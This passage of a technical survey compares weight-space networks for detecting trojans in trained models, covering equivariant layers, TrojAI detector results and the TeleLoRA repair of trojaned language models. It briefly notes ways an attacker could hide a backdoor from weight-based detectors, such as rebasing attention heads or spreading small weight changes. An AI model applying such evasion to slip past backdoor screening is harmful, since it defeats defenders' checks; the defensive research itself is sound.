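A single linear layer followed by an average gives the detector only averages of the weights. Applying a nonlinearity to each number separately after every equivariant layer makes the detector more powerful. For the small network, suppose an equivariant layer takes each first-layer weight, adds the outgoing weight of the neuron it enters, and subtracts 7. The nonlinearity then replaces negative numbers with zero, and the last step adds up the results.

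| Order of the neurons | Weight plus outgoing weight | After the nonlinearity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5, 6, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 8, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Swapped in the first layer only | 7, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The two equivalent orderings get the same total, and the third network gets a different one. Without the nonlinearity, this method would miss the difference, as sorting does, because the numbers in the second column have the same sum in every row.

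A practical detector stores several numbers, called channels, for each weight, and each coefficient becomes a small matrix that mixes the channels. Stacking equivariant layers lets information from distant parts of the inspected network reach each weight. A pooling step then averages the entries of each weight matrix and each bias vector, which leaves 2L numbers per channel for an L-layer network. An ordinary neural network turns these numbers into one score, such as the probability of a trojan, and the whole system can train on labelled models with cross-entropy.

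The layers before pooling store features for every weight. With 16 channels, each layer would store about 2 billion numbers for an input model the size of GPT-2 Small. Zhou and colleagues named memory and the lack of support for transformers as the main problems left to solve.

### Early results against flattened weights

Neither of the 2023 papers tested trojan detection. Their main experiments used networks that store images, and Zhou and colleagues added networks that store 3D shapes. The table gives the papers' test accuracies for classifying the stored object.

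| Stored objects | Flattened weights | With reordered copies | Neural functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14.5% | 21.0% | 92.9% |
| Clothing images | 12.5% | 15.9% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.9% | 18.9% | 46.6% |
| 3D shapes (ShapeNet) | 25.4% | 33.8% | 88.7% |
| 3D scans (ScanNet) | 32.9% | 45.5% | 65.9% |

These differences are large, and Navon and colleagues found similar ones with DWSNets. They also tested whether a weight-space network could take an image classifier's weights and produce a correction that made the classifier work on rotated, noisy and discoloured photographs. Accuracy on these photographs was 60.9% without a correction, 64.3% with one from a plain network on flattened weights, 67.7% if the weights were aligned first, and 71.4% with DWSNets.

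The comparison with alignment is probably too favourable to DWSNets. On the digit networks, the alignment algorithm had not finished one iteration after 24 hours, so Navon and colleagues loosened its tolerance and built the reference model from a sample of 1,000 networks. A better alignment might have scored higher, but the difficulty of computing one is a reason to prefer built-in symmetry.

Modeling the connections between neurons helped on some tasks but not others. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to predict which 5% of an untrained model's weights to keep. A stripped-down version that processed each weight on its own did slightly better than the full equivariant version, with the pruned CIFAR-10 models reaching 42.6% accuracy rather than 41.4%. But the stripped-down version's error was almost three times the full version's when the task was to thicken a stored digit by editing the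 weights.

Neuron order also does not explain all the variation between networks that store the same image. DWSNets reached 67.1% accuracy with one stored network per clothing image and 75.1% with ten, each trained from a different initialization. The extra networks would not have helped if they differed only in neuron order.

### Layers from a list of axis names

*Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Finn and Harrison, 2024) gives an algorithm that derives these layers automatically, since working them out by hand for each new architecture would be slow. The user names every axis of every tensor and gives the same name to axes that permute together. In a two-layer network, the first weight matrix might have the axes (hidden, input), its bias the axis (hidden), and the second matrix the axes (output, hidden). The algorithm uses the shared name "hidden" to determine that the rows of the first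 matrix permute with the columns of the second.

For each pair of input and output tensors, the algorithm lists every way to group their axes so that all axes in a group have the same name. Each grouping gives one term of the layer. Axes in the same group share an index, and the algorithm sums over the index of any group that contains only input axes. When the input and output are the same matrix and its two axes have different names, the result is the four-parameter layer again, with sums in place of means.

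| Old and new rows | Old and new columns | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Grouped | The entry itself |
| Grouped | Separate | Row sum |
| Separate | Grouped | Column sum |
| Separate | Separate | Sum of the whole matrix |

Recurrent networks have matrices that connect a set of neurons to itself, so both axes have the same name and there are 15 groupings. The additional terms include a neuron's connection to itself and the reverse of the original connection, from j to k instead of from k to j. Zhou, Finn and Harrison prove that the algorithm always finds every linear equivariant map. However, the number of terms can grow quickly with the number of axes. Mapping a tensor with three axes to itself takes 8 terms if the axes have different names, but 203 if they share one.

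"Universal Neural Functionals" tested whether 10,000 recurrent networks trained to do addition could be ranked by success rate from their weights. The universal neural functional scored 0.897, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and a network given simple statistics of each tensor scored 0.884. The small gap suggests that success at addition, like the accuracy of image classifiers, shows mostly in the overall distribution of the weights.

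The algorithm can also handle a transformer. Zhou, Finn and Harrison used it in a learned optimiser, a network that decides how to update another network's weights during training, and applied the optimiser to a language model with two blocks and 32-dimensional token embeddings. It usually reduced the loss faster than the alternatives, but they did not judge a finished model in this experiment. Axis names can describe only permutations, so they leave out the changes of basis that attention heads allow. Each architecture still needs its own weight-space network, as with DWSNets and the linear classifiers of Huster and colleagues.

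### What these networks can represent

Restricting a network to equivariant layers might prevent it from computing something a detector needs. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) settle most of this question for feed-forward input networks. They first prove that DWSNets, neural functionals and two designs that encode the input network as a graph can all approximate the same functions. The attention-based neural functional transformer can too, if no two neurons in a hidden layer have the same bias. The choice between these designs therefore depends on how much compute they need and how easy they are to train.

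They next prove that equivariant networks can approximate any property that depends only on the function a model computes, to any accuracy, provided that the property varies continuously and the weights are bounded. The proof builds on a result by Navon and colleagues, who showed that DWSNets can imitate the input network's calculation on any chosen input. Some layers multiply the weights by the input values, others add up the products for each neuron, and the process repeats through the network. In principle, a weight-space network could therefore learn to run the suspect model on possible triggers.

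This theorem applies to many natural measures of a trojan. For example, the largest change in output that a small patch can cause depends only on the model's function and varies continuously with it. However, a detector that relies only on the function could not tell a deliberately planted weakness from an identical accidental one.

Other properties, such as the average size of the weights, depend on the weights themselves and can differ between two models that compute the same function. Dayan and colleagues prove that equivariant networks sometimes fail on these properties. Their counterexample is a pair of networks whose second weight matrices differ in rank, though no equivariant layer can distinguish them. In a simple pair of this kind, each network connects four hidden neurons to four others with weights of 0 and 1, and each neuron has two nonzero connections. These connections form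 two separate groups in one network and a single ring in the other. If everything else is uniform, all the row and column means agree. This failure should not matter for properties of the function, because two networks that no equivariant detector can separate must compute the same function.

The problem disappears when every neuron in a hidden layer has a different bias. Equivariant networks can then approximate any continuous property that doesn't depend on neuron order, and any continuous equivariant map from weights to weights, which would include one that marks suspicious weights. The proof sorts the neurons by bias, flattens the weights in that order and applies an ordinary neural network. Sorting by the size of each neuron's incoming weights also works.

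Neurons in the same layer rarely share a bias at full precision, but often do after coarse rounding. Dayan and colleagues checked 60,000 digit networks with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. All had distinct biases at full precision, as did 98% with 16-bit biases, but fewer than 1% did with 8-bit biases. When several measures of incoming weight size could be used as alternatives to the bias, about 80% of the networks had distinct values at 8 bits. Wider layers produce more ties. With 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 Small, and 65,536 evenly spread 16-bit values, about 72 pairs of neurons in each layer would share a bias, so a detector would have to distinguish them by their weights.

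Dayan and colleagues extend the result to transformers by ordering the attention coordinates by the size of their value and output weights. Their theorem uses the symmetries of one particular graph encoding, so it does not prove that these are exactly the symmetries of the transformer's function. Caution is warranted because Kozyra and Bronstein found that an earlier encoding had some of the symmetries wrong.

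### What universality means with a few hundred models

A universality theorem guarantees that a suitable setting of the parameters exists if the network is large enough. It does not guarantee that training will find that setting or that the result will work on new models, and Dayan and colleagues leave both questions to future work. An ordinary neural network on flattened weights is also universal, by a classic result from around 1990, but it scored only 14.5% on the stored digits.

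With a small training set, universality can be a disadvantage. If 200 models have distinct biases and none is a reordering of another, a large enough equivariant network can fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect fit is therefore as uninformative as it is for the linear classifier. The network in the proof would also be a fragile detector. If two neurons have biases of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change to either one can reverse their order and move all their weights to different positions in the flattened vector.

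Symmetry helps more by making each training model stand for all its reorderings, so the detector can use its data to learn the differences that matter. For a network with three weight matrices, an equivariant layer with 16 channels has 5,632 coefficients, without biases. That is still many more than the number of models in a typical TrojAI round, but it doesn't grow with the width of the input network.

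A little evidence suggests that equivariant networks can learn from relatively few examples. Navon and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce sine waves, then trained each method to predict a wave's frequency from the network's weights. With at most 800 training networks, and even when trained on a small fraction of them, DWSNets had much lower errors than the alternatives. But frequency is a simple property, and the input networks had only about 1,200 parameters. The digit experiments used 55,000 training networks, while most of the TrojAI rounds in Huster and colleagues' comparison had between 120 and 290.

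For models with a shared ancestor, ignoring neuron order may discard useful information, as sorting did. An equivariant detector can partly recover this information by identifying neurons from their connections. A defender could also supply the ancestor's weights as a second input channel, pairing each weight with its original value. Neither of the 2023 papers tested this, and it would fail if the neurons were shuffled, as reference subtraction does.

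## Permutation-symmetric detectors in the TrojAI programme

The SRI team in TrojAI tested permutation-symmetric networks on trojan detection, which the 2023 papers on equivariant networks did not do. Reese and colleagues describe the team's networks and report their scores on six rounds. Other weight-based detectors competed in most of the same rounds, so these results are the most direct evidence on whether built-in symmetry helps to find trojans.

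Trojan detectors already used the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. These values stay the same when an attacker reorders the neurons, and SRI wanted a network that could learn other features with this property.

### From a Taylor series to a layer

SRI derives its layers from a Taylor series, which writes a function as a constant plus first-order terms, second-order terms and so on. For three inputs, the series up to second order has one constant, three first-order coefficients and nine second-order ones, or 13 in total. Suppose the function must be invariant to the order of its inputs. The three first-order coefficients must then be equal. The three coefficients that multiply an input by itself must also be equal, as must the six that multiply two different inputs. Only four free coefficients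 remain, and the series becomes

f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + (c − d) Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²,

where c is the coefficient of the squares and d that of the products of different inputs. The number stays at four however many inputs there are, whereas an unrestricted series for 100 inputs has 10,101 coefficients. This form is also faster to compute, because it needs only two sums instead of a product for every pair of inputs.

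The same reasoning applies to a weight matrix X whose rows and columns can each be reordered. Every permitted term is a product of entries, summed over some of their row and column positions. Programmers call this operation an einsum, short for Einstein summation. The first-order terms are the entry itself, its row mean and its column mean, as in the four-parameter layer. (The overall mean appears when a second layer averages the row means.) At second order, SRI adds the product of two entries in the same position. At third order, it adds

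(XXᵀX)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ Xᵢₖ Xₗₖ Xₗⱼ.

SRI's published code stops there. The team's analysis requires no new terms at fourth order and two more at fifth.

Each weight has several channels, as in a neural functional. A layer first applies a small dense map to the channels of each weight, using the same coefficients for every weight, and splits the resulting channels into eight groups. A pooling step then copies one group, averages another over rows and a third over columns, multiplies two groups entry by entry, and combines the last three in a triple product like the one above. A second dense map mixes the five results. SRI stacks several of these layers with nonlinearities between them and averages at the end to get an invariant score. With the settings in SRI's example code, the network has about 27,000 parameters regardless of matrix size.

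Neural functionals and DWSNets connect the neurons of adjacent matrices but use only sums of weights within each layer. SRI's design instead processes each matrix separately and uses products of weights.

### What the third-order term adds

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows of X. If each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, neurons with similar weights have a large dot product. The product XXᵀX replaces each row of X with a sum of all the rows, weighted by their dot products with it. Row and column means do not show which rows are alike.

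The connection with singular values follows from the singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values and U and V are rotations or reflections. Since UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices,

XXᵀX = US³Vᵀ.

Multiplying this matrix by X entry by entry and summing the products gives the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. The second-order term gives only the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared weights.

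The two connection patterns from the previous section show the difference. The two separate groups have rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the ring has rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1).

| Property | Two groups | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Every row and column mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Singular values | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 1.41, 1.41, 0 |
| Sum of their squares | 8 | 8 |
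| Entries of XXᵀX where X is 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Entries of XXᵀX where X is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of their fourth powers | 32 | 24 |

When the rest of the network is uniform, a single triple product can still distinguish these patterns, but DWSNets, neural functionals and sorting cannot. This could matter for detecting trojans because, for instance, if several neurons learn to respond to the same trigger, their incoming weights may become more alike without much change in any average.

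The extra information takes more computation. For an n by n matrix, the means require about n² operations and the triple product about 2n³. With n = 1,000, the triple product takes two billion multiplications for each channel in each layer.

### Histograms and raw weights

SRI built two kinds of weight-based detector with these networks. One describes each layer of the input network by 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues. A symmetric network then combines the layers, treating them as an unordered set. The histograms already discard the order of the neurons, so the symmetric network only has to ignore the order of the layers. This detector's scores are therefore weak evidence about equivariant processing of neurons.

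The other detector learns its own features from the weight matrices of fully connected layers, so it is the real test of the einsum design. SRI tried it on only one round because of its memory use. The intermediate features for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 GB of GPU memory. With SRI's example settings, the first dense map in each of the detector's layers turns every weight into 128 numbers. For ten million weights, these take up about 5 GB, and training has to store several such arrays for each detector layer. For the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 Small, one array would take about 63 GB.

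SRI chose round 12, which consisted of small networks that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious. NIST released 120 of them for training, half of them trojaned. According to Reese and colleagues, the networks had two to seven layers and took 135 properties of a file as input, such as its page count. To plant a trojan, the test team selected between 3 and 30 of the properties that mattered most to a clean model. They set these to particular values in some of the harmless training files and left the labels unchanged. A malicious file with the same values could then pass as harmless.

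On this round, the histogram detector reached an AUC of 0.67 and the raw-weight detector 0.80. Cross-entropy also improved, from 0.62 to 0.55. The same team tested both detectors on the same models, and both detectors ignored layer order, so the difference is good evidence that a symmetric network can learn more from raw weights than from these histograms. But the comparison covers only one pair of submissions on one round, and the input networks had no attention layers.

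SRI also tried a detector based on gradients, which measure how a model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The team computed these gradients on inputs containing triggers, summarised them in 100-bin histograms and made the detector invariant to the order of both layers and inputs. It scored 0.91 on the PDF round, 0.90 on round 11's image classifiers and 0.51 on round 13's object detectors. These scores are not directly comparable with the others, because the detector needs triggered inputs as well as the weights. SRI suggests that the inputs in round 13 may not have activated the trojans, or that the triggers may have been too varied to produce consistent patterns. A symmetric network that examined how the models misclassified triggered inputs did better on that round, with an AUC of 0.76.

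### Comparison with simpler detectors

SRI lists its results by dataset name instead of round number. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* gives the datasets in order, so all but one of SRI's names can be matched to a round. The exception is "object-detection-aug2022", which is not on NIST's list. Its score almost certainly belongs to object-detection-jul2022, which NIST labels round 10, because that is the only object-detection dataset from 2022.

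Another TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, used fixed statistics of the weights. These include the mean, spread and extremes of each layer, how asymmetric and heavy-tailed its distribution is, several matrix norms, the rank and the singular values. In some cases ICSI also computed statistics for each channel of a layer, which can reveal a local change that averaging over the whole layer would hide. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns to separate clean and trojaned models. The basic statistics don't depend on neuron order, so this method has much of the invariance that SRI built into its networks.

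The table gives the AUCs of the detectors that use only weights, with the unsorted base configuration for the linear classifier.

| Round | Input networks | SRI, histograms | SRI, raw weights | Linear classifier | ICSI statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | 0.88 | – | 0.96 | – |
| 11 | Image classifiers | 0.68 | – | 0.99 | – |
| 12 | PDF malware classifiers | 0.67 | 0.80 | – | 0.99 |
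| 13 | Object detectors | – | – | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement-learning agents | 0.98 | – | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question-answering models | – | – | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement-learning agents | – | – | 0.89 | 0.95 |

SRI's detectors do not have the best score on any of these rounds. The round 12 result is especially important because fixed statistics and a standard classifier scored 0.99, while the learned einsum network scored 0.80. On rounds 10 and 11, the linear classifier could benefit from the models' shared ancestors, but that was not its only advantage, since its sorted version without a reference still scored 0.92 and 0.98.

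ICSI's method also did considerably better than the linear classifier on round 13. It computed many features for that round, including the eigenvalues of many weight tensors, and took about 34 hours to process it, compared with at most 50 minutes for any other round.

### Testing SRI's explanations

Besides the assumption about layer order, SRI gives a second possible reason for its weaker results: 100-bin histograms may not capture enough information.

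The PDF results partly support the second explanation. Replacing the histograms with raw weights raised the AUC by 0.13, even though the detector still ignored layer order. But limited histograms can't explain why the raw-weight detector was still so far behind ICSI, whose statistics come from the same models' weights. Layer order might explain some of that gap. The first layer of a PDF classifier processes the file's properties and the last produces the verdict, so the same pattern of weights can mean different things in each.

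Training is another possible cause. SRI's network had to learn useful features from 120 models, while ICSI supplied them in advance. SRI also notes that products of several weights can become very large and that stabilising training needs further research. The raw-weight detector also treats the 135 file properties as interchangeable. The most important properties are probably similar across clean models, so many triggers may involve the same ones, but the detector can't use this information. Position labels on the inputs, which Zhou and colleagues used in their neural functionals, might make it usable.

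The histograms may have been a greater handicap on round 11, where the models had shared ancestors, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. Suppose the weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, so that each of the 100 bins is 0.01 wide. A weight that moves by 0.001 has only about a one in ten chance of crossing into another bin, and the weights that leave a bin are mostly replaced by others that enter. The histogram therefore hardly changes, while a sorted list of the weights still records the small shifts. This could explain much of the difference between SRI's 0.68 and the 0.98 of the linear classifier on sorted weights. However, the linear classifier also keeps track of which layer each weight comes from, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to binning.

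The gradient detectors scored about 0.9 on rounds 11 and 12 despite having both of the limitations that SRI mentions. On round 14, the ordinary histogram detector scored 0.98. Neither limitation prevents good detection when the trojan leaves a strong enough trace in the histograms. SRI does not report running the same detector with and without labels for each layer's position, which would be needed to measure the effect of layer order directly.

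### What the language round shows about transformers

SRI's histogram detector scored 0.77 on round 9, its only all-transformer round. According to NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, the triggers were short phrases or words such as "standard", in 17 configurations. Some reversed the sentiment a model assigned to a text, but only if they appeared in a particular part of it. Others made a model treat an answerable question as unanswerable.

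An AUC of 0.77 shows that trojans in these transformers left traces in the distributions of weights or eigenvalues. The round combined three architectures and three tasks, so this is also some evidence that coarse features can work across different kinds of transformer. The result does not show that equivariant layers help with attention, because the symmetric network processed histograms instead of individual neurons or heads. The round also didn't test reordering, since the models had shared ancestors.

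Histograms also don't respect all the symmetries of attention. Multiplying a head's query matrix by 2 and dividing its key matrix by 2 leaves the attention scores unchanged, but doubles the spread of the query weights and halves that of the key weights. An attacker could therefore alter the histograms without affecting the model's behaviour.

Huster and colleagues also reported 0.77 on this round, but the agreement is a coincidence. They averaged over nine separate classifiers trained on extra models, whereas SRI's figure is a single AUC computed across models with different tasks and architectures.

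### Detection in larger models

With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, ICSI found that detection accuracy fell as models grew. The team attributes this to an attacker's ability to spread a trojan over many small weight changes in a large model. Suppose a trigger must raise a neuron's total input by 1, and each active input has a value of 1. With one active input, the attacker has to change its weight by 1. With 100, changing each weight by 0.01 has the same effect and is much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

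ICSI warns that other factors could also produce this trend. A larger model has more layers and channels to summarise, so the detector has more features and needs more training models to avoid overfitting. The architectures also differed in more than size, and trojans may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers. An equivariant detector could help if the main problem is the number of features, because its parameter count does not grow with the width of the input network, but its symmetry won't strengthen the trojan's signal if that signal is simply weaker in larger models.

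ICSI's results on the programme's malware rounds fit the same pattern. ICSI scored 0.99 on the small PDF classifiers and on round 17's simple networks for Android apps, but 0.72 on round 18's much deeper ResNets for detecting malicious network traffic. However, the three rounds used different data and triggers, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

Round 9 provides some support for the idea that spare capacity hides trojans. On question answering, NIST could not train ELECTRA and DistilBERT to the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.80 that it required for RoBERTa, so it lowered the requirement to 0.73 for ELECTRA and 0.68 for DistilBERT. Both models were apparently closer to the limit of what they could learn, and Huster and colleagues found trojans in them more easily than in RoBERTa.

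Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the defender has a reference set. A method that works in one domain often needs substantial changes to work in another. Pruning a model or storing its weights at lower precision can also hide a trojan's traces or produce similar traces in a clean model. One TrojAI team therefore suggests screening models quickly with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to look for direct evidence of a trojan.

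The programme also made training sets smaller over time, and some later rounds provided only one clean and one trojaned model. That gives a meta-classifier very little to learn from, whether or not it is equivariant. A method from a team at the University of California San Diego can work without any training models. It adds up the final-layer weights for each class and checks whether one total is unusually large. A trojan that sends every input with the trigger to one class tends to increase that class's total, because a much wider range of inputs must be assigned to it. If the totals for four classes are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 3.0, the gap between the top two is 1.6 and the full range is 2.0. The ratio, 0.8, is the statistic in Dixon's Q-test for outliers. This statistic doesn't depend on the order of the hidden neurons, but the method only suits trojans that affect all inputs and networks whose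 final features are never negative.

### Repairing language models with TeleLoRA

SRI later used its symmetric networks to repair language models. In *TeleLoRA*, Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce a correction for a trojaned model without being given the trigger. The correction is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which is added to a weight matrix and has far fewer parameters than the matrix.

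For a layer that computes Wx + b, TeleLoRA produces two matrices, U and V, each with r rows and one column for each coordinate of x. The repaired layer computes

W(I + VᵀU)x + b,

where I is the identity matrix. To choose U and V, the network examines the layer's activations, meaning the values of x that the model produces on a sample of reference texts. It arranges these in a matrix with one row per text and one column per coordinate, and applies einsum layers that include the XXᵀX term. If the coordinates of x change places, the columns of U and V change places in the same way, so the repair has the same effect on the reordered model.

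Using activations makes the input much smaller. About 50 reference texts were often enough, so a layer with 4,096 input coordinates gives a matrix of 204,800 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a square weight matrix of the same width. Lin and colleagues also shared one generator per layer type, such as the query projections, across all the blocks of a model. These and other measures let them train on language models of up to 8 billion parameters within 24 GB of memory, whereas the earlier detector needed more than that for ten modestly sized weight matrices.

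The TrojAI repair benchmark supplied one clean and one trojaned language model for training. Lin and colleagues added six public models and created 1,000 examples for each of the eight. Each example paired a question containing a trigger or a jailbreak prompt (text designed to bypass a model's safeguards) with the answer a clean model gave to the original question. They tested TeleLoRA on 21 hidden models with undisclosed architectures and triggers.

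The benchmark's main score, fidelity, is the fraction of the attack's success that the repair removes times the fraction of general ability that the model keeps. If a repair reduces the attack's success rate from 100% to 60% and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 0.60 to 0.54, its fidelity is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

| Measure | TeleLoRA | Perspecta, a competing team |
|---|---|---|
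| Attack success after repair | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| MMLU, trojaned models | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| MMLU, clean models | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Fidelity | 0.51 | 0.52 |

TeleLoRA weakened the trojans more than Perspecta's method did, but it did more damage to the models' general ability. Its fidelity was higher than that of an ordinary adapter trained on all the examples (0.45), but the triggers still worked 59% of the time on average after the repair.

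These results concern trojaned transformers much larger than any in SRI's detection experiments, but they don't measure detection, because TeleLoRA produces a repair for every model it receives without classifying the model as clean or trojaned. Lin and colleagues did not compare it with a similar generator that lacked the symmetry, so the results can't show how much the symmetry contributed. The symmetry did have a practical benefit, because with it the same generator could work on models of different widths whose coordinates have no common order.

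## Transformer-NFN and the symmetries of attention

Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix changes SRI's histograms but not the model's output. Many other changes to an attention head's weights also leave the output the same, and reorderings are only a small part of them. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, worked out all the symmetries of an attention layer and built Transformer-NFN, a weight-space network that respects them. They tested it on predicting the accuracy of small transformers, not on trojaned models, so their results bear on trojan detection only indirectly.

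### Two products per head

Let X hold the vectors of the tokens, one per row, and write Q, K, V and O for a head's query, key, value and output matrices. If the residual stream has width D and the head has width d, then Q, K and V have D rows and d columns, while O has d rows and D columns. Leaving out biases, the head adds

softmax(XQ(XK)ᵀ/√d) XVO

to the layer's output. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. Since (XK)ᵀ = KᵀXᵀ, the head's contribution is also

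softmax(X(QKᵀ)Xᵀ/√d) X(VO).

The four matrices therefore affect the model only through two products, QKᵀ for the attention scores and VO for what the head adds to the residual stream.

Many different matrices have the same products. Take any invertible d by d matrix M and replace Q by QM and K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. Then

QM(K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QMM⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

In the same way, a second invertible matrix N can turn V into VN and O into N⁻¹O. This is the general-linear symmetry of attention. M and N change the basis of the head's internal coordinates, which no other part of the model uses. For example, M can be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the coordinates, or twice the identity matrix, which doubles the queries and halves the keys.

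M and N each contain d² numbers, so a head of width 64 has 8,192 continuous dimensions of freedom. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and thus about 1.18 million such dimensions, roughly 1% of its parameter count. The heads in each block can also be reordered. An attacker can use this freedom to rewrite a model's weights without training data, and the model will behave exactly as before, apart from rounding errors.

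### The same head in two bases

The table shows a head of width 2 that reads a stream of width 2. The first token has the vector (1, 0) and the second has (1, 1). The new basis uses the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

| | Original basis | New basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the query matrix | (1, 0) and (2, 1) | (2, 1) and (5, 3) |
| Rows of the key matrix | (1, 1) and (0, 2) | (0, 1) and (−2, 4) |
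| Query of the second token | (3, 1) | (7, 4) |
| Keys of the two tokens | (1, 1) and (1, 3) | (0, 1) and (−2, 5) |
| Scores of the second token | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Its attention weights | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

The original query matrix contains 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the new one contains 1, 2, 3 and 5. A permutation can't turn one set into the other, so a detector that handles only permutations still treats these as two different models. It might learn to give them similar scores, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

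Simple statistics have the same problem. The Frobenius norm of the query matrix rises from 2.4 to 6.2, and its singular values also change. The norm and singular values of QKᵀ stay the same, because this product has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 2) in both bases.

Differences of this kind also arise in ordinary training. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave the first attention layer of six-layer transformers new random weights and retrained it several times with the rest of the model frozen. They then interpolated linearly between the weights of two versions and measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the average of the two endpoint losses. The barrier should be small if the two versions use matching coordinates. Matching only the order of the heads left 62% to 91% of the original barrier, depending on the dataset and position encoding.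 Matching the bases as well left about 7% to 12%. Independently trained heads therefore seem to differ in basis as well as order.

This suggests extending alignment, one of the remedies for neuron order, to the bases of attention heads. But when the researchers retrained whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, they found no alignment that removed the barrier. They could not tell whether their method had missed a good alignment or whether none existed.

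### Why attention has no other symmetries

Suppose two attention layers give the same output for every input of every length. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, reordering the heads and changing their bases is enough to turn one layer into the other.

The proof first shows that heads with different query-key products sum to zero for every input only if VO is zero in every head. To show this, Tran and colleagues consider sequences with one token x and many copies of another token y. The attention from x to y is then an S-shaped function of a number that depends on QKᵀ. S-shaped functions with different slopes are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero.

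Subtracting one layer from the other then gives zero for every input, so each head must cancel against a head in the other layer that has the same QKᵀ and VO. This pairing gives the permutation of the heads. Any two ways of splitting a matrix of rank d into factors of width d differ only by an invertible d by d matrix, which is a standard result in linear algebra. Applying this result to QKᵀ and VO gives M and N.

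The theorem needs three conditions:

- **The head is no wider than the stream.** GPT-2 Small easily meets this, with heads of width 64 and a stream of width 768.
- **Both products have rank d, the highest possible for a head of width d.** If the second column of Q were zero, the second column of K would have no effect and could contain any numbers. Invertible changes of basis don't account for all of these alternatives.
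- **No two heads in a layer have the same QKᵀ.** Two such heads would have identical attention weights, so only the sum of their VO products would matter. In a stream of width 1, for example, products of 3 and 7 could become 4 and 6.

Almost all possible weights meet the last two conditions, so exceptions should be rare in trained models. Pruning can create exceptions, because a head whose weights are all zero has rank zero.

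The theorem covers only the attention layer. Tran and colleagues point out that the rest of the block has symmetries that Transformer-NFN leaves out. If the nonlinearity is ReLU, max(0, x), doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, allows further changes of scale and sign.

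### How Transformer-NFN reads a block

For every head, Transformer-NFN computes QKᵀ and VO and adds them to the block's weights as extra inputs. Each Transformer-NFN layer then takes weighted sums of all these numbers. As with DWSNets, the symmetry forces many of the coefficients to be equal, but here it also forces some to be zero. Suppose the final score contained a weighted sum of the entries of Q. Doubling Q and halving K would double that sum without changing the model, so its coefficients must all be zero. The same argument removes K, V and O, so the only attention terms left are the two products.

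The table lists what remains in the final, invariant layer.

| Part of the block | What the invariant layer uses |
|---|---|
| QKᵀ | The sum over heads, with a coefficient for each entry |
| VO | The sum over heads, with a coefficient for each row |
| First feed-forward matrix | The sum of all entries |
| Second feed-forward matrix | The sum over hidden neurons, with a coefficient for each output coordinate |
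| First feed-forward bias | The sum of all entries |
| Second feed-forward bias | Each entry, with its own coefficient |

The network starts with equivariant layers, which produce a new version of every weight matrix. They multiply each query matrix Q on the left by a learned D by D matrix Φ, shared across heads. This respects any change of basis M because Φ(QM) = (ΦQ)M. The layers treat keys and values similarly, and they replace each entry of O with a combination of that entry and its row sum. For the first feed-forward matrix, they combine the four terms of the four-parameter layer with sums from the rest of the block, including the attention products. ReLU acts only on the feed-forward part, since applying it to individual query weights would break the general-linear symmetry.

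Ordinary neural networks process the input network's embedding and its final classifier. A last network combines their outputs with those from the blocks and predicts the accuracy.

The design needs many coefficients because it gives the stream coordinates at a block's input and output a fixed order. One set of coefficients links every entry of QKᵀ to every output coordinate of the second feed-forward matrix, so its size grows as D³. For GPT-2 Small, this set alone would contain 453 million coefficients for each pair of input and output channels.

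### What the sums over heads leave out

Transformer-NFN applies only linear maps to the attention weights before it multiplies them and adds up the heads, so everything it uses from a block's attention comes from two matrices, the sum of QKᵀ over the heads and the sum of VO over the heads. Summing removes the information about which query-key product belongs with which value-output product.

Take a stream of width 1, so that each product is a single number, and let the two heads exchange their query-key products.

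| | Head 1: QKᵀ, VO | Head 2: QKᵀ, VO | Sum of QKᵀ | Sum of VO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | 7 | 10 |
| After the exchange | 5, 3 | 2, 7 | 7 | 10 |

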